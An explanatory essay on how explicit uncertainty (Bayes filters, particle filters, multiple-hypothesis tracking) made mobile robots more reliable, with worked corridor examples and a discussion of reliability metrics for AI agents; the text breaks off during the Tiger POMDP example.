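# Explicit Uncertainty and Reliability: What Robotics Can Teach About the Rare Failures of AI Agents

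## What does it mean for a machine to represent its uncertainty?

Probabilistic robotics is an approach to programming robots in which the software keeps a probability for every situation the robot might be in and uses all of those probabilities to choose actions. Its roots go back to the early 1960s, and by 2000 it had become the dominant method for many problems in mobile robotics. It displaced programs that acted on a single best guess about the world as though it were true. This change matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Agents now do a good deal of skilled work but still occasionally fail without warning. If storing probabilities made robots reliable, it might do the same for agents, but the robots' reliability may have had another cause, and agents may differ from robots in ways that matter.

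### A robot among identical doors

Suppose a robot has a map of a corridor that loops around one floor of a building. The map divides the corridor into ten one-metre stretches, with identical doors in stretches 1, 4 and 6. Someone switches the robot on in the corridor without entering its position. The *state* is the set of facts about the world that matter to the task, some of which the robot cannot observe directly. Here it is the number of the stretch where the robot stands. An *observation* is a sensor reading that depends on the state without fully revealing it. This robot's sensor registers either "door" or "no door". It registers "door" 80% of the time beside a door and 10% of the time beside bare wall.

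The sensor registers a door. A program that keeps a *point estimate*, meaning a single best guess with no record of the alternatives, must now pick one of three positions that fit equally well. If it breaks ties by taking the lowest number, it stores "1", but the robot is really at 4. The robot rolls two metres forward, the program adds two and stores "3", and the sensor registers another door. The map has no door at 3. The robot is now at stretch 6, but the program can't work that out from memory because it discarded stretch 4 one step earlier. It can treat the new reading as a sensor error and carry on from the wrong place, or it can start from nothing. This is called *deterministic pruning*, which means using a fixed rule to discard every possibility but the best-looking one, so that later evidence cannot bring the others back.

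The alternative is to store a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. (The term is technical and doesn't imply a mind.) *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) explains the idea with almost the same case. In the ten-stretch corridor, the belief starts at 10% everywhere. The program then weights each position by how well it predicts the sensor reading, so after the first reading each of the three doors has about 26% and each of the other seven stretches has 3%. When the robot rolls two metres, the probabilities all shift by two metres. (A real program would also blur them a little, since wheels slip.) After the second door reading, stretch 6 has 63%, four other stretches have 8% each, and the remaining five have 1% each. The program has now located the robot without needing a correct guess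 at the start.

Fox and colleagues point out that places away from any door keep some probability because one sighting from a noisy sensor cannot rule them out. Because of these small remaining probabilities, the robot could still have corrected its belief if the first reading had been a false alarm.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), notes that a program can extract both a best guess and a measure of uncertainty from a belief, and describes two uses for the measure. A route planner can avoid paths that would be dangerous if the position were wrong, or it can choose a movement mainly because it will help show where the robot is. At 63% confidence, a robot that has to deliver something through the door at stretch 6 might sensibly roll on and take another reading first.

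A point estimate can still be a reasonable choice. In a corridor with one door and a good sensor, the two programs would act alike nearly all the time, and the point estimate takes less computation. They act differently only when the evidence is ambiguous. If ambiguity is rare, the failures that result from using a point estimate are rare too, and a developer may see none of them in testing.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

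The word "deterministic" is confusing here because engineers use it for two unrelated properties. In aviation it usually means repeatable. FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), a circular from the United States Federal Aviation Administration, defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome from the preceding operations and data, within a specific period of time and with repeatability. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022), from the European regulator, uses the same wording, which both agencies took from an industry standard. The American circular addresses the risk that two programs on different cores of one chip can compete for the same memory, and the delay may leave a safety-critical program too little time to finish. The circular is not legally binding, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it needs another way to show compliance with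 the airworthiness rules.

In robotics, "deterministic" can also describe an estimator that keeps one hypothesis and drops the rest, as in the corridor example. The debate over whether representing uncertainty makes machines reliable is about this property. An estimator can be repeatable whether it keeps one hypothesis or several.

Software can store probabilities and still behave repeatably. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compares TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today, with its successor, ACAS X. TCAS bases its decisions on point estimates of where the other aircraft is. ACAS X uses a belief, in the form of a finite set of weighted sample states. It looks up the value of each possible manoeuvre in each sample state in a stored table, averages the values using the weights, and advises the manoeuvre with the best average. The same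 belief and the same table always yield the same advice. Regulators have accepted both systems as international standards.

A system that uses machine learning may still be deterministic. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned algorithms that stay fixed in service, which it counts as deterministic, from those that keep changing in operation. A glossary from the aviation news outlet The Air Current also says that a "frozen" machine-learning model on suitable hardware may be deterministic.

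Conversely, software can be unrepeatable and still follow a single hypothesis. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents five times on each task. Where the model allowed it, they set "temperature", the parameter that controls random word choice, to zero. Results still varied between runs, and the remaining sources of variation include arithmetic rounding and server load. Such an agent can behave differently from one run to the next while committing to a single reading of its instructions in each run.

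### Explicit and implicit uncertainty

Variation between an agent's runs carries information. If an agent picks one customer record in seven runs out of ten and a different record in the other three, the split is a sign that the request was ambiguous. But no single run contains the split. Someone has to run the agent repeatedly, count the answers and store the count before anything can act on it. Until then, the agent's uncertainty is only implicit. *Explicit uncertainty* means uncertainty stored as probabilities that the rest of the system, or a person, can read and use.

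It is harder to tell whether the activity inside a neural network represents uncertainty. A network that maps camera images straight to steering commands has no variable labelled "position" and no list of alternatives, yet its internal numbers may differ between a clear scene and a confusing one, and its later layers may respond to the difference. Gammelli and colleagues argue that end-to-end learned systems blur the boundaries between perceiving, estimating and acting, but that a robot still needs each of those abilities to some degree, and the network organises them differently. By the same reasoning, a network might handle uncertainty well without displaying it. This possibility is one of the better reasons to doubt that stored probabilities are necessary. However, an engineer cannot easily check such a network, or set a rule like "stop below 90%".

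The distinction is even less clear in language models, because they do compute explicit probabilities, one for each possible next word fragment. These are probabilities of text, so a model can spread them over five phrasings of the same wrong answer, and the spread then reflects doubt about the wording, not the facts. An agent can also state its confidence when asked. Rabanser and colleagues collected their confidence scores this way, prompting each agent to rate itself after it had finished. A person can use such a score to decide whether to check the work, but it comes too late to change what the agent did.

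### Calibration and discrimination

A stored probability is useful only if it tracks what happens, which it can do in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, so 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence should succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate successful attempts from failed ones. Suppose a machine completes 80 of 100 tasks and fails 20, and consider three ways it might have scored them.

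| Confidence scores | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | Perfect | None |
| 60% on each of the 80 successes, 50% on each of the 20 failures | Poor | Perfect |
| 95% on 80 tasks, of which 76 succeed; 20% on 20 tasks, of which 4 succeed | Perfect | Good, with some errors |

A score of 80% on every task matches the overall success rate but is nearly useless, since it doesn't show which tasks to check. Scores of 60% for every success and 50% for every failure are badly wrong as probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate, and here the average gap is 42 percentage points. Yet a supervisor who reviewed every task scored below 55% would catch every failure. With the mixed scores in the bottom row, handing the 20 doubtful tasks to a person leaves a failure rate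 of 5% on the rest, compared with 20% across all tasks.

Discrimination seems more valuable than calibration for preventing rare failures, because it lets a machine stop on the tasks it is more likely to fail. Calibration matters when the stakes vary. A 5% risk of failure may be acceptable for a draft email but not for a bank transfer, and only a calibrated score shows that the risk is 5%.

### Measuring reliability

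The simplest measure of reliability is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which suits separate tasks. For a machine that runs continuously, engineers more often use the *mean time between failures*, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. A robot that fails four times in 200 hours has a mean time between failures of 50 hours. This measure varies widely in practice. Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly somewhat more than 75 million hours a year, so that rate means one collision every eight or nine years. Airspace design, air traffic control, pilots and collision avoidance software all help keep the rate this low.

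A machine with a high success rate can still seem unreliable to someone who depends on it every day. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.8^5, or 33%. At 99% per attempt, the chance of a hundred successes in a row is 37%. AI researchers call the chance that k attempts all succeed pass^k. They use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which exceeds 99.9% for the 80% machine with five attempts. A developer who quotes pass@k will therefore rate the same product as more reliable than a customer who needs every attempt to succeed.

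The independence assumption may not hold. One agent might always complete 80% of its tasks and always fail the other 20%, while another has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the chance that five attempts at a randomly chosen task all succeed is 80% for the first and 33% for the second. *Outcome consistency*, the extent to which repeated attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail, captures this difference. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. An agent that failed everything would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Consistency still matters because users can learn to work around fixed weaknesses but not erratic ones.

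Rare failures are hard to measure in any of these ways, because a test may contain none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) discusses a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is clearly not zero, but the *rule of three* gives a ceiling: after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which here is 3%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The approximation needs at least 30 trials. The ceiling is a worst case, and the best estimate can be much lower. For a hospital with 50 patients and no preventable deaths, Quigley and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 6% and a best estimate of 0.8%.

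The same rule gives the number of tests needed to support a claim of reliability. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or roughly 4,700 with one failure. The experiments by Rabanser and colleagues used one set of 165 tasks and another of 26, with five basic runs of each task. Even 825 flawless runs on the larger set could only show that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, and repeated runs of one task are weaker evidence than runs of different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a much stricter target from aviation, the FAA's goal of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take three billion hours without such an error, or about forty years of flying by every jet in the world. Because observation alone can't establish so low a rate, aviation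 also relies on simulation and on rules about how engineers build the system.

### Thrun's conjecture

Sebastian Thrun gave the standard argument for explicit uncertainty in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* (2000), a Carnegie Mellon University report. He argued that a robot that carries a notion of its own uncertainty, and acts accordingly, will do better than one that does not. Thrun was not neutral, since he had helped build the museum robots that made the approach well known, but he presented the claim as a conjecture. His reasons were that probabilistic programs cope better with poor sensors, noise and changing surroundings, scale better to complex environments, and can work with cruder models of the world. He conceded that they need more computation and usually have to approximate the robot's belief because they cannot calculate it exactly.

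The conjecture requires a robot to represent its uncertainty and also to act on it. The second condition is easy to overlook, but a belief that no decision uses changes nothing. "Do better" is also vague, since a robot could finish more tasks on average and still suffer the same rare disasters. Faster computers could also explain the improvement. Thrun credits the recent successes both to better algorithms and to the immense computing power that had become available on cheap machines, and a robot of 1999 that outperformed a robot of 1985 had a faster processor as well as a belief. The cleanest test would run programs with and without such a belief on the same robot, with the same sensors, map and computer, and count the failures of each. If the failures were rare, the test would have to run for a very long time.

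## How did robots fail when they kept only their best guess?

Until the mid-1990s, most mobile robots kept only one estimate of their position at a time. Designers had several methods for computing it, but in all of them the program resolved any uncertainty immediately and then proceeded as if there had been none.

### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning means working out a position from movement alone. Sensors measure how far each wheel has turned, and the program adds each small movement to the previous position. It treats the wheel measurements as the true distance and stores only the latest position.

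The total drifts because wheels slip. *Passive Mapping and Intermittent Exploration for Mobile Robots* (Engelson, 1994) cites another roboticist's estimate that the error in a typical office is about 10% of the distance travelled over several metres. At that rate, a robot that has travelled ten metres is off by one metre, roughly the width of a door. Errors in direction can do more damage. A robot that turns 5 degrees too far and then rolls 20 metres ends up 1.7 metres to one side of the position its program calculates.

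Dead reckoning can't correct its own errors, because the wheel counts would be the same in any corridor and so contain no evidence that the estimated position is wrong. The error tends to grow as the robot moves. Dead reckoning is good enough for short distances, but over longer ones a robot has to check its position against its surroundings.

### Landmark-based navigation

A robot that navigates by landmarks has a map of places it can recognise, such as corridor junctions and doorways. It follows instructions like "take the second corridor on the right, go to the end and stop". The program reads the robot's range sensors and adds one to a count if it decides there is an opening alongside. It then discards the readings and keeps only the count.

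This design was itself meant to fix the buildup of error in dead reckoning. Kuipers and Byun (1991), in *A Robot Exploration and Mapping Strategy Based on a Semantic Hierarchy of Spatial Representations*, observed that methods for building purely metric maps, which record exact distances, were often brittle when the machinery was imprecise and the sensors made errors. Their robot adjusted its position at each distinctive place until it reached a well-defined spot, so it didn't carry the error from one stretch into the next.

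But the program has to make yes-or-no decisions, and a wrong one can put the robot in the wrong corridor. Suppose someone is standing in the entrance to the first corridor as the robot passes, and the sensors register a wall. The program counts the second corridor as the first and sends the robot into the third instead of the second. The robot can still follow every later instruction, so it drives to the end of the third corridor and stops, and the program records a successful delivery.

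*Becoming Increasingly Reliable* (Simmons, 1994) proposed that engineers deal with failures like this by starting with plans that work under normal conditions, then adding reactions to problems they had not anticipated. Simmons thought it extremely difficult to design a reliable robot from the start because the robot and its surroundings are so uncertain. Simmons's software let engineers add monitors, which detect signs of trouble, and exception handlers, which respond to it, without rewriting the plan. Engineers used this method to build a walking rover and an indoor office robot that could each travel long distances among obstacles on their own.

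A monitor might well catch the missed corridor. If the corridors are 10 metres apart, the wheel count will be near 20 metres instead of the planned 10 or so, and an alarm set at 13 metres will go off. But if the robot drives 30 metres to a row of offices with doors two metres apart and then skips one door, the wheel count may already be off by three metres, so the monitor can't clearly detect the extra two. Even when the alarm goes off, the robot still has to find out where it is, because the program kept no list of the other places it might have been.

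### Nearest-neighbour data association

*Data association* means deciding which known object a sensor reading comes from. The simplest rule is nearest neighbour. The program uses the robot's estimated position to predict what it should observe from each landmark on the map, then picks the landmark whose prediction is closest to the actual reading. If even the closest prediction is too far off, the program rejects the reading as noise.

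Designers often paired this rule with a Kalman filter, which stores the position as a bell curve with a best estimate and a standard deviation. The standard deviation measured how far off that estimate might be, but it did not account for the possibility that the program had matched a reading to the wrong landmark.

For example, suppose a corridor has doors at 20 and 22 metres and no others nearby. The robot is beside the door at 20 metres, but its wheels have slipped, so the program estimates the robot's position as 21.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The sensor detects a door directly alongside, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The program wrongly matches this reading to the door at 22 metres, because that door is 0.8 metres from the estimated position and the door at 20 metres is 1.2 metres from it.

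By the program's own figures, this match has only about a 60% chance of being right, assuming the reading came from one of the two doors. The filter still treats the match as certain. It averages the old estimate with the door's position, giving more weight to the more precise of the two, and gets 21.97 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The estimate is now off by nearly 2 metres, up from 1.2, even though its standard deviation is a fifth of what it was.

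The robot then rolls two metres and actually reaches the door at 22 metres, but the program places it at 23.97 metres, where the map has no door. The mismatch is nearly six standard deviations, even after allowing for sensor noise and a 10% error in the last movement. The program rejects any reading more than three standard deviations off, so it discards this correct one, which could have exposed the mistake.

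### How one wrong match bends a map

A wrong match does more damage when the robot is building the map as it goes. The robot needs the map to work out its position and its position to draw the map, so an error in either spreads to the other.

Suppose a robot maps a corridor that runs in a 100-metre loop. By the time it returns to the start, its estimated position has drifted by several metres. When it sees a door, its program has to decide whether this is the first door it mapped. If the program makes the right match, it can measure the drift and correct the whole loop. If it instead picks a neighbouring door four metres away from the right one, it will apply a false correction of four metres. Spreading this correction evenly along the route moves a landmark halfway round by two metres, even though the robot may have measured that landmark accurately. On later trips, the robot will use the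 distorted map as though it were correct. If the program rejects a correct match, the map will contain the same door twice.

Thrun explained in 2000 why the Kalman filter was so vulnerable to this kind of failure. To use the filter for mapping, a program has to know which door the robot is facing, not just that there is a door. Many designers therefore extracted a few uniquely identifiable features, at the risk of discarding the rest of the sensor data. Some newer methods guessed which feature the robot was seeing, but Thrun found that they tended to be brittle when a guess was wrong. The filter's estimates are optimal when the identities are known and its other assumptions hold, so the weakness was in the matching step that came before it.

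### Why the error persists

Deterministic pruning, which sets a position's probability to zero, is permanent because each new sensor reading multiplies the probability the position already has, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. A program that stores only one position has in effect assigned zero probability to all the others.

A few sensor readings can greatly raise a very small probability, but no number of readings can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the robot gives its true position a probability of 0.1% and a wrong position the other 99.9%. The door sensor in the ten-stretch corridor was eight times as likely to register "door" beside a door as beside bare wall. If the sensor now registers "door" at four places where the true position predicts a door and the wrong one predicts wall, the odds of 1 to 999 are multiplied by 8⁴, or 4,096, and the probability of the true position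 rises to about 80%.

Later readings may even seem to confirm the wrong position. A program that stores only one position can either match a reading to something near that position or reject it as noise. In a building with many similar doors, it will often find a match, even though many of the readings would have fit the true position at least as well.

Recovery therefore needs a separate mechanism, which must first detect the error. Engelson and McDermott (1992) argued for building one in *Error correction in mobile robot map learning*. Most earlier work had tried to reduce the number of errors entering the map. Engelson and McDermott expected diminishing returns from this and concentrated on finding and correcting errors afterwards. They listed the types of mistake a mapping program can make and checked for the inconsistencies each would cause.

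Engelson's 1994 system worked this way, using four main rules to match the robot's current situation to a place on the map. Two handled normal travel, and two handled cases where an earlier mistake had left the positions inconsistent. The rules for normal travel took priority, and if no rule applied, the program added a new place to the map. The system could also track several possible positions at once. It used upper and lower bounds on each position instead of probabilities, because Engelson considered slippage, bumps and voltage fluctuations too irregular to model.

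Like a probability of zero, those bounds ruled positions out completely. A bad reading could shift them until they no longer contained the true position, so Engelson stored a second, wider set of bounds for the program to fall back on. The basic mapping method worked in simulation with a robot that wandered at random, which is weaker evidence than a test in a real building. Still, it shows that designers were already keeping alternatives and repairing mistakes without using probabilities.

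### The arithmetic of early commitment

Suppose a landmark-following robot commits to a wrong guess at one junction in 100, and one such mistake is enough to spoil a trip. On a trip with 20 junctions, the probability that the robot gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of these trips fail.

Better sensors improve these figures a great deal, but they also make the remaining failures harder to find in testing.

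| Wrong commitments | Share of 20-junction trips spoiled | Chance that 100 test trips show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 junctions | 18% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 junctions | 2% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 junctions | 0.2% | 82% |

At one error in 10,000 junctions, the robot will probably pass a test of 100 trips without a single failure. If it then makes 20 trips a day, it will end up in the wrong place about once every 25 days. The program still settles each junction on one reading and discards the alternative, but it now takes a more unusual event to cause a wrong decision, such as a trolley parked across an opening as the robot passes, and testers are less likely to have thought of it. For a robot that carries post, one lost trip in 500 may be acceptable. On a route with 1,000 junctions, though, a robot with the same sensors would still have about a 10% chance of committing to at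 least one wrong reading.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never recovers. Real errors probably cluster at confusing junctions, which makes some routes much worse than average and others nearly safe. Recovery can also help as much as better sensing. If monitors catch nine out of ten wrong commitments in time to save the trip, a robot that errs at one junction in 100 fails on only 2% of its trips, the same as a robot without monitors that errs at one junction in 1,000. So Simmons's approach could in principle have made robots much more reliable without storing any probabilities. Its weakness is that the errors the monitors miss are likely to be the ones nobody anticipated.

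### The kidnapped robot problem

The kidnapped robot problem is a standard test of recovery in robotics. Someone picks up a robot that has correctly located itself and puts it down somewhere else without giving it the new position. The robot then has to work out where it is. This is harder than starting with no position, because the program has to abandon a confident but false estimate.

Dead reckoning fails outright when a robot is lifted and put down somewhere else, because the wheels don't turn in the air and the program carries on from the old position. A landmark-following program resumes its count in the wrong corridor. A program that uses nearest-neighbour matching rejects readings that don't fit its old position and accepts any that fit by chance, which could be quite a few in a building with a regular layout.

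People seldom carry a robot off in the middle of a delivery, but a robot that takes a wrong turn without detecting it is in much the same position. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1999) called the ability to recover from such failures essential for truly autonomous robots. That seems right for a robot working alone, but an occasional reset may be only a nuisance if a technician is nearby. The test doesn't measure how often a robot gets lost in ordinary use.

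Thrun counted the kidnapped robot among the problems that, in 2000, only certain probabilistic programs could solve. Kalman filters are also probabilistic, but Thrun reported that they tend to do badly on it. Even the particle filter, which represents a belief by a set of weighted samples, needed slight modifications before it recovered well. Storing probabilities is therefore not enough if the robot assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong place.

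### The case for the older designs

Robots kept only one position partly because tracking the alternatives took much more computation. A single position on a flat floor takes three numbers, two for location and one for heading. To cover a floor of 50 by 20 metres in 10-centimetre squares, with headings 5 degrees apart, a program would need 7.2 million probabilities and would have to revise them after every movement and reading. Thrun noted that even with a Kalman filter, the time needed to calculate a map can grow with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features can multiply the work by eight. In practice, the method had handled maps with several hundred free parameters. On the computers of the 1980s, discarding alternatives may have been the only way to keep a robot moving.

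Designers could also make the building less ambiguous. Engelson describes a courier robot from the company TRC that delivered non-critical items to hospital patients. It navigated using beacons in the hospital and a detailed map that its installers had programmed in advance. A robot that can identify each beacon rarely has to guess between identical doors, so a single best guess is usually enough. However, someone has to prepare each new building and update the map when the building changes.

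Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to using an internal model at all. A typical robot of the early 1980s sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and only then moved, by which time the surroundings might have changed. In 1986 Brooks proposed connecting sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours that run at the same time. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and higher layers pursue more specific aims by overriding the ones below. If a higher layer fails, the lower ones continue to work, so the robot may stop making progress but still avoids obstacles. Brooks's robots moved quickly through laboratories while others stood still to plan. One of them, Herbert, was programmed to find and retrieve soda cans in an office.

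The reactive approach avoids early commitment by storing almost nothing about the world. A false reading may make the robot swerve, but the next reading replaces it, so no mistaken position stays in memory to distort later decisions. This works well when the current readings contain everything the robot needs, as they mostly do for avoiding obstacles. But a robot with no memory cannot deliver a parcel to the second of three identical doors. Its sensors register the same thing at each door, so it must react the same way at all three. Brooks's layers could hold small amounts of information, which would help a robot count the doors, but it could still miscount.

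Simmons changed his approach within a year of publishing the case for monitors. *Probabilistic Robot Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (Simmons and Koenig, 1995) described an office robot whose program kept a probability for every location it might be in and updated these probabilities by combining landmarks with rough distances. The design still had a reactive part, a separate layer that steered the robot around obstacles using its current sensor readings.

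## How does a robot track several possibilities and act on them?

The office robot that Simmons and Koenig described in 1995 used its probabilities both to track its position and to choose its next move. Tracking uses a short formula that 1990s computers could handle. Calculating the best move from those probabilities is far harder, and robots of the period relied on shortcuts.

### The Bayes filter

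A *Bayes filter* is a two-step procedure that updates a belief after each action and each observation. The prediction step moves probability to wherever the action may have taken the robot. The correction step then raises the probability of the states that fit the new observation and lowers the rest. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, a for the action and o for the observation:

Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

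Correction: b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × b̄(s′) ÷ P(o)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action takes the robot from s to s′, and the sum covers every way of arriving at s′. P(o | s′) is the probability of the observation if the robot is at s′. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, rescales the results to add up to 100%. An engineer has to supply models of the robot's movement and its sensor.

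In the ten-stretch corridor from before, the sensor registers "door" 80% of the time beside a door and 10% of the time beside bare wall. It has registered one door, and the robot now receives a command to roll forward two metres. This time the wheels can slip, so the robot moves two metres with probability 80%, and one or three metres with probability 10% each. The sensor then registers a second door.

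| Stretch | After the first reading | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (door) | 25.8% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| 4 (door) | 25.8% | 5.5% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 6 (door) | 25.8% | 21.3% | 54.9% |
| 7 | 3.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| 9 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

For stretch 6, the prediction step adds 80% of the probability at stretch 4, 10% of the probability at stretch 5 and 10% of the probability at stretch 3, for a total of 21.3%. The correction step multiplies this by 0.8, because there is a door at stretch 6, and gets 17.0%. The products for all ten stretches add up to 31.0%, and dividing 17.0 by 31.0 gives stretch 6 a probability of 54.9%. With perfect wheels it was 63%, so slippage has made the robot less certain. Stretch 4 still has 14%, because the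 robot may have started at stretch 1 and overshot, or started beside the wall at stretch 2 after a false alarm.

A robot can also learn from not seeing something. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a row of four squares. The third is the goal, which the robot would recognise, and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east twice, with a 10% chance each time of going west instead, and never sees the goal. The filter then assigns a 74% probability to the easternmost square, since a robot that had started further west would probably have reached the goal by now.

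The program can delete each reading after using it to update the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief already contains everything in the robot's history that bears on its present state. This depends on the Markov assumption, which for a robot with a map means that only its position has a lasting effect on its sensor readings. A crowd of museum visitors breaks the assumption by blocking the sensors for minutes at a time. Fox and colleagues therefore updated the belief only with readings that were probably caused by objects on the map.

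### Storing the belief

The formula doesn't specify how a program should store the belief, and the choice limits which beliefs the program can hold.

A Kalman filter stores one bell-shaped hump. For a robot on a flat floor, this takes only nine numbers, three for the best estimate of location and heading and six for the likely size of the errors and the correlations between them. The hump widens when the filter predicts the effect of a movement and narrows when it corrects the estimate with a sensor reading. If the standard deviation of the robot's position is 0.3 metres and a movement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the result is 0.5 metres, because the squares of the standard deviations add up. A sensor reading with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres then reduces it to about 0.35 metres.

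A probability distribution with a single peak can't represent the belief that a robot is in one of two separate places. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single-peaked distribution wide enough to cover both would peak between the fifth and sixth floors, where the robot probably isn't. Kalman filters use this kind of distribution. Fox and colleagues found them robust and accurate at tracking a robot from a known starting point, but the filters usually need to be given that starting point.

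A grid divides the floor into cells and stores a probability for each combination of cell and heading, so the belief can have any number of peaks. Fox and colleagues used cells of 10 to 40 centimetres and headings 2 or 5 degrees apart. At 5-degree spacing, a 50-by-20-metre floor needs 7.2 million probabilities with the smallest cells and 450,000 with the largest. Simmons and Koenig had divided the building much more coarsely to save computation, but Fox and colleagues report that a fine grid is typically about ten times as accurate. A fine grid can also use raw distances from the sensors, so the program doesn't first have to check whether a reading shows a door.

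Most cells in a fine grid have almost no probability, yet the computer must store them all. A particle filter instead represents the belief by a set of weighted sample states, which gather where the probability is high. To update the set, the program repeats three operations:

1. Draw a sample from the current set, favouring those with larger weights.
2. Move it as the robot moved, with a random amount of slip.
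3. Weight it by the probability of the new sensor reading at its new position.

When the new set is as large as the old one, the program rescales the weights and repeats the process. The next round of drawing makes several copies of the samples with high weights and drops most of those with low weights. With 1,000 samples in the ten-stretch corridor, redrawing after the second door reading would leave about 550 in stretch 6, 140 in stretch 4 and 10 in stretch 10.

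*Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Dellaert, Fox and colleagues, 1999) found this method faster and more accurate than earlier grid methods, with less memory. *Monte Carlo Localization* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) reported a tenfold reduction in computation. The program in that paper also changed the number of samples as it ran, using large sets only when it needed them. According to Thrun, slightly modified versions located a robot reliably with as few as 100 samples.

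However, a small set of samples can lose a possibility by chance. With 100 samples, stretch 10 should receive about one, and there is a 35% chance that it receives none. A particle filter therefore also prunes possibilities, but at random, and it mostly drops positions that were already improbable. One remedy Thrun mentions is to draw some samples from positions that fit the latest reading, regardless of the old belief.

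### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

Engineers who tracked aircraft and other moving targets faced a harder form of data association, because a sensor may detect several objects at once without identifying them. Nearest-neighbour matching commits to one set of matches at every scan. In the late 1970s Donald Reid, an engineer at the aerospace company Lockheed, proposed delaying that decision by maintaining several hypotheses about the matches (Chong and Reid, 2024, *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking*). When he published the method in 1979, he had written only enough code, on punched cards, to produce the paper's figures.

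A hypothesis here accounts for every detection by attributing it to a known target, a new target or a false detection (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019, *Target Tracking Le 4*). *Computer Vision II* (Leibe, 2014) outlines how a program tracks several hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the program uses ordinary Kalman filters to estimate where the targets are. When new detections arrive, it creates "children" of each hypothesis, one for each plausible way of matching the detections, and calculates the probability of each child. It then merges hypotheses that have become nearly the same and deletes the least probable.

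A multiple-hypothesis tracker would have helped the robot beside the door at 20 metres, whose program chose the door at 22 metres because that match had a 60% chance of being right. The tracker would have kept both matches, with one Kalman filter placing the robot at 21.97 metres and another at 20.05 metres. The robot then rolled two metres and detected another door, a reading that the nearest-neighbour program rejected as noise. A robot that started at 20.05 metres would now be almost exactly beside the door at 22 metres, while one that started at 21.97 metres would be beside bare wall. Given the corridor sensor's error rates, the reading is eight times as likely in the first case, so the tracker would raise the probability of the correct match from 40% to 84%.

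The difficulty is the number of hypotheses. If every detection has three plausible explanations, ten detections give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. *m-best S-D assignment algorithm with application to multitarget tracking* (Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom, 2017) describes an algorithm that finds the few best combinations within a sliding window of recent scans almost directly, without listing them all. The algorithm still prunes hypotheses deterministically, but usually only after several scans, when most of the wrong ones have matched the detections badly. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) reviews the method's later use in surveillance and other fields.

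### Acting on a belief

Thrun divides the probabilistic approach into perception and control, and in 2000 he judged control much the less developed of the two. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a program can in some cases choose actions by finding the most probable state and doing whatever would be right there. They argue that this doesn't work in general, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark or ask for directions.

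Roboticists model the choice as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the two sets of probabilities that the Bayes filter uses, and a reward or penalty for each action in each state. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief, chosen to earn the highest total reward on average. An action that gathers information, such as looking at a sign, takes time and changes the belief, and it is evaluated in the same way as any other action.

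In the Tiger problem, a robot stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. The robot can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time. At the start, each door has a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, so opening one at random earns (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 points on average.

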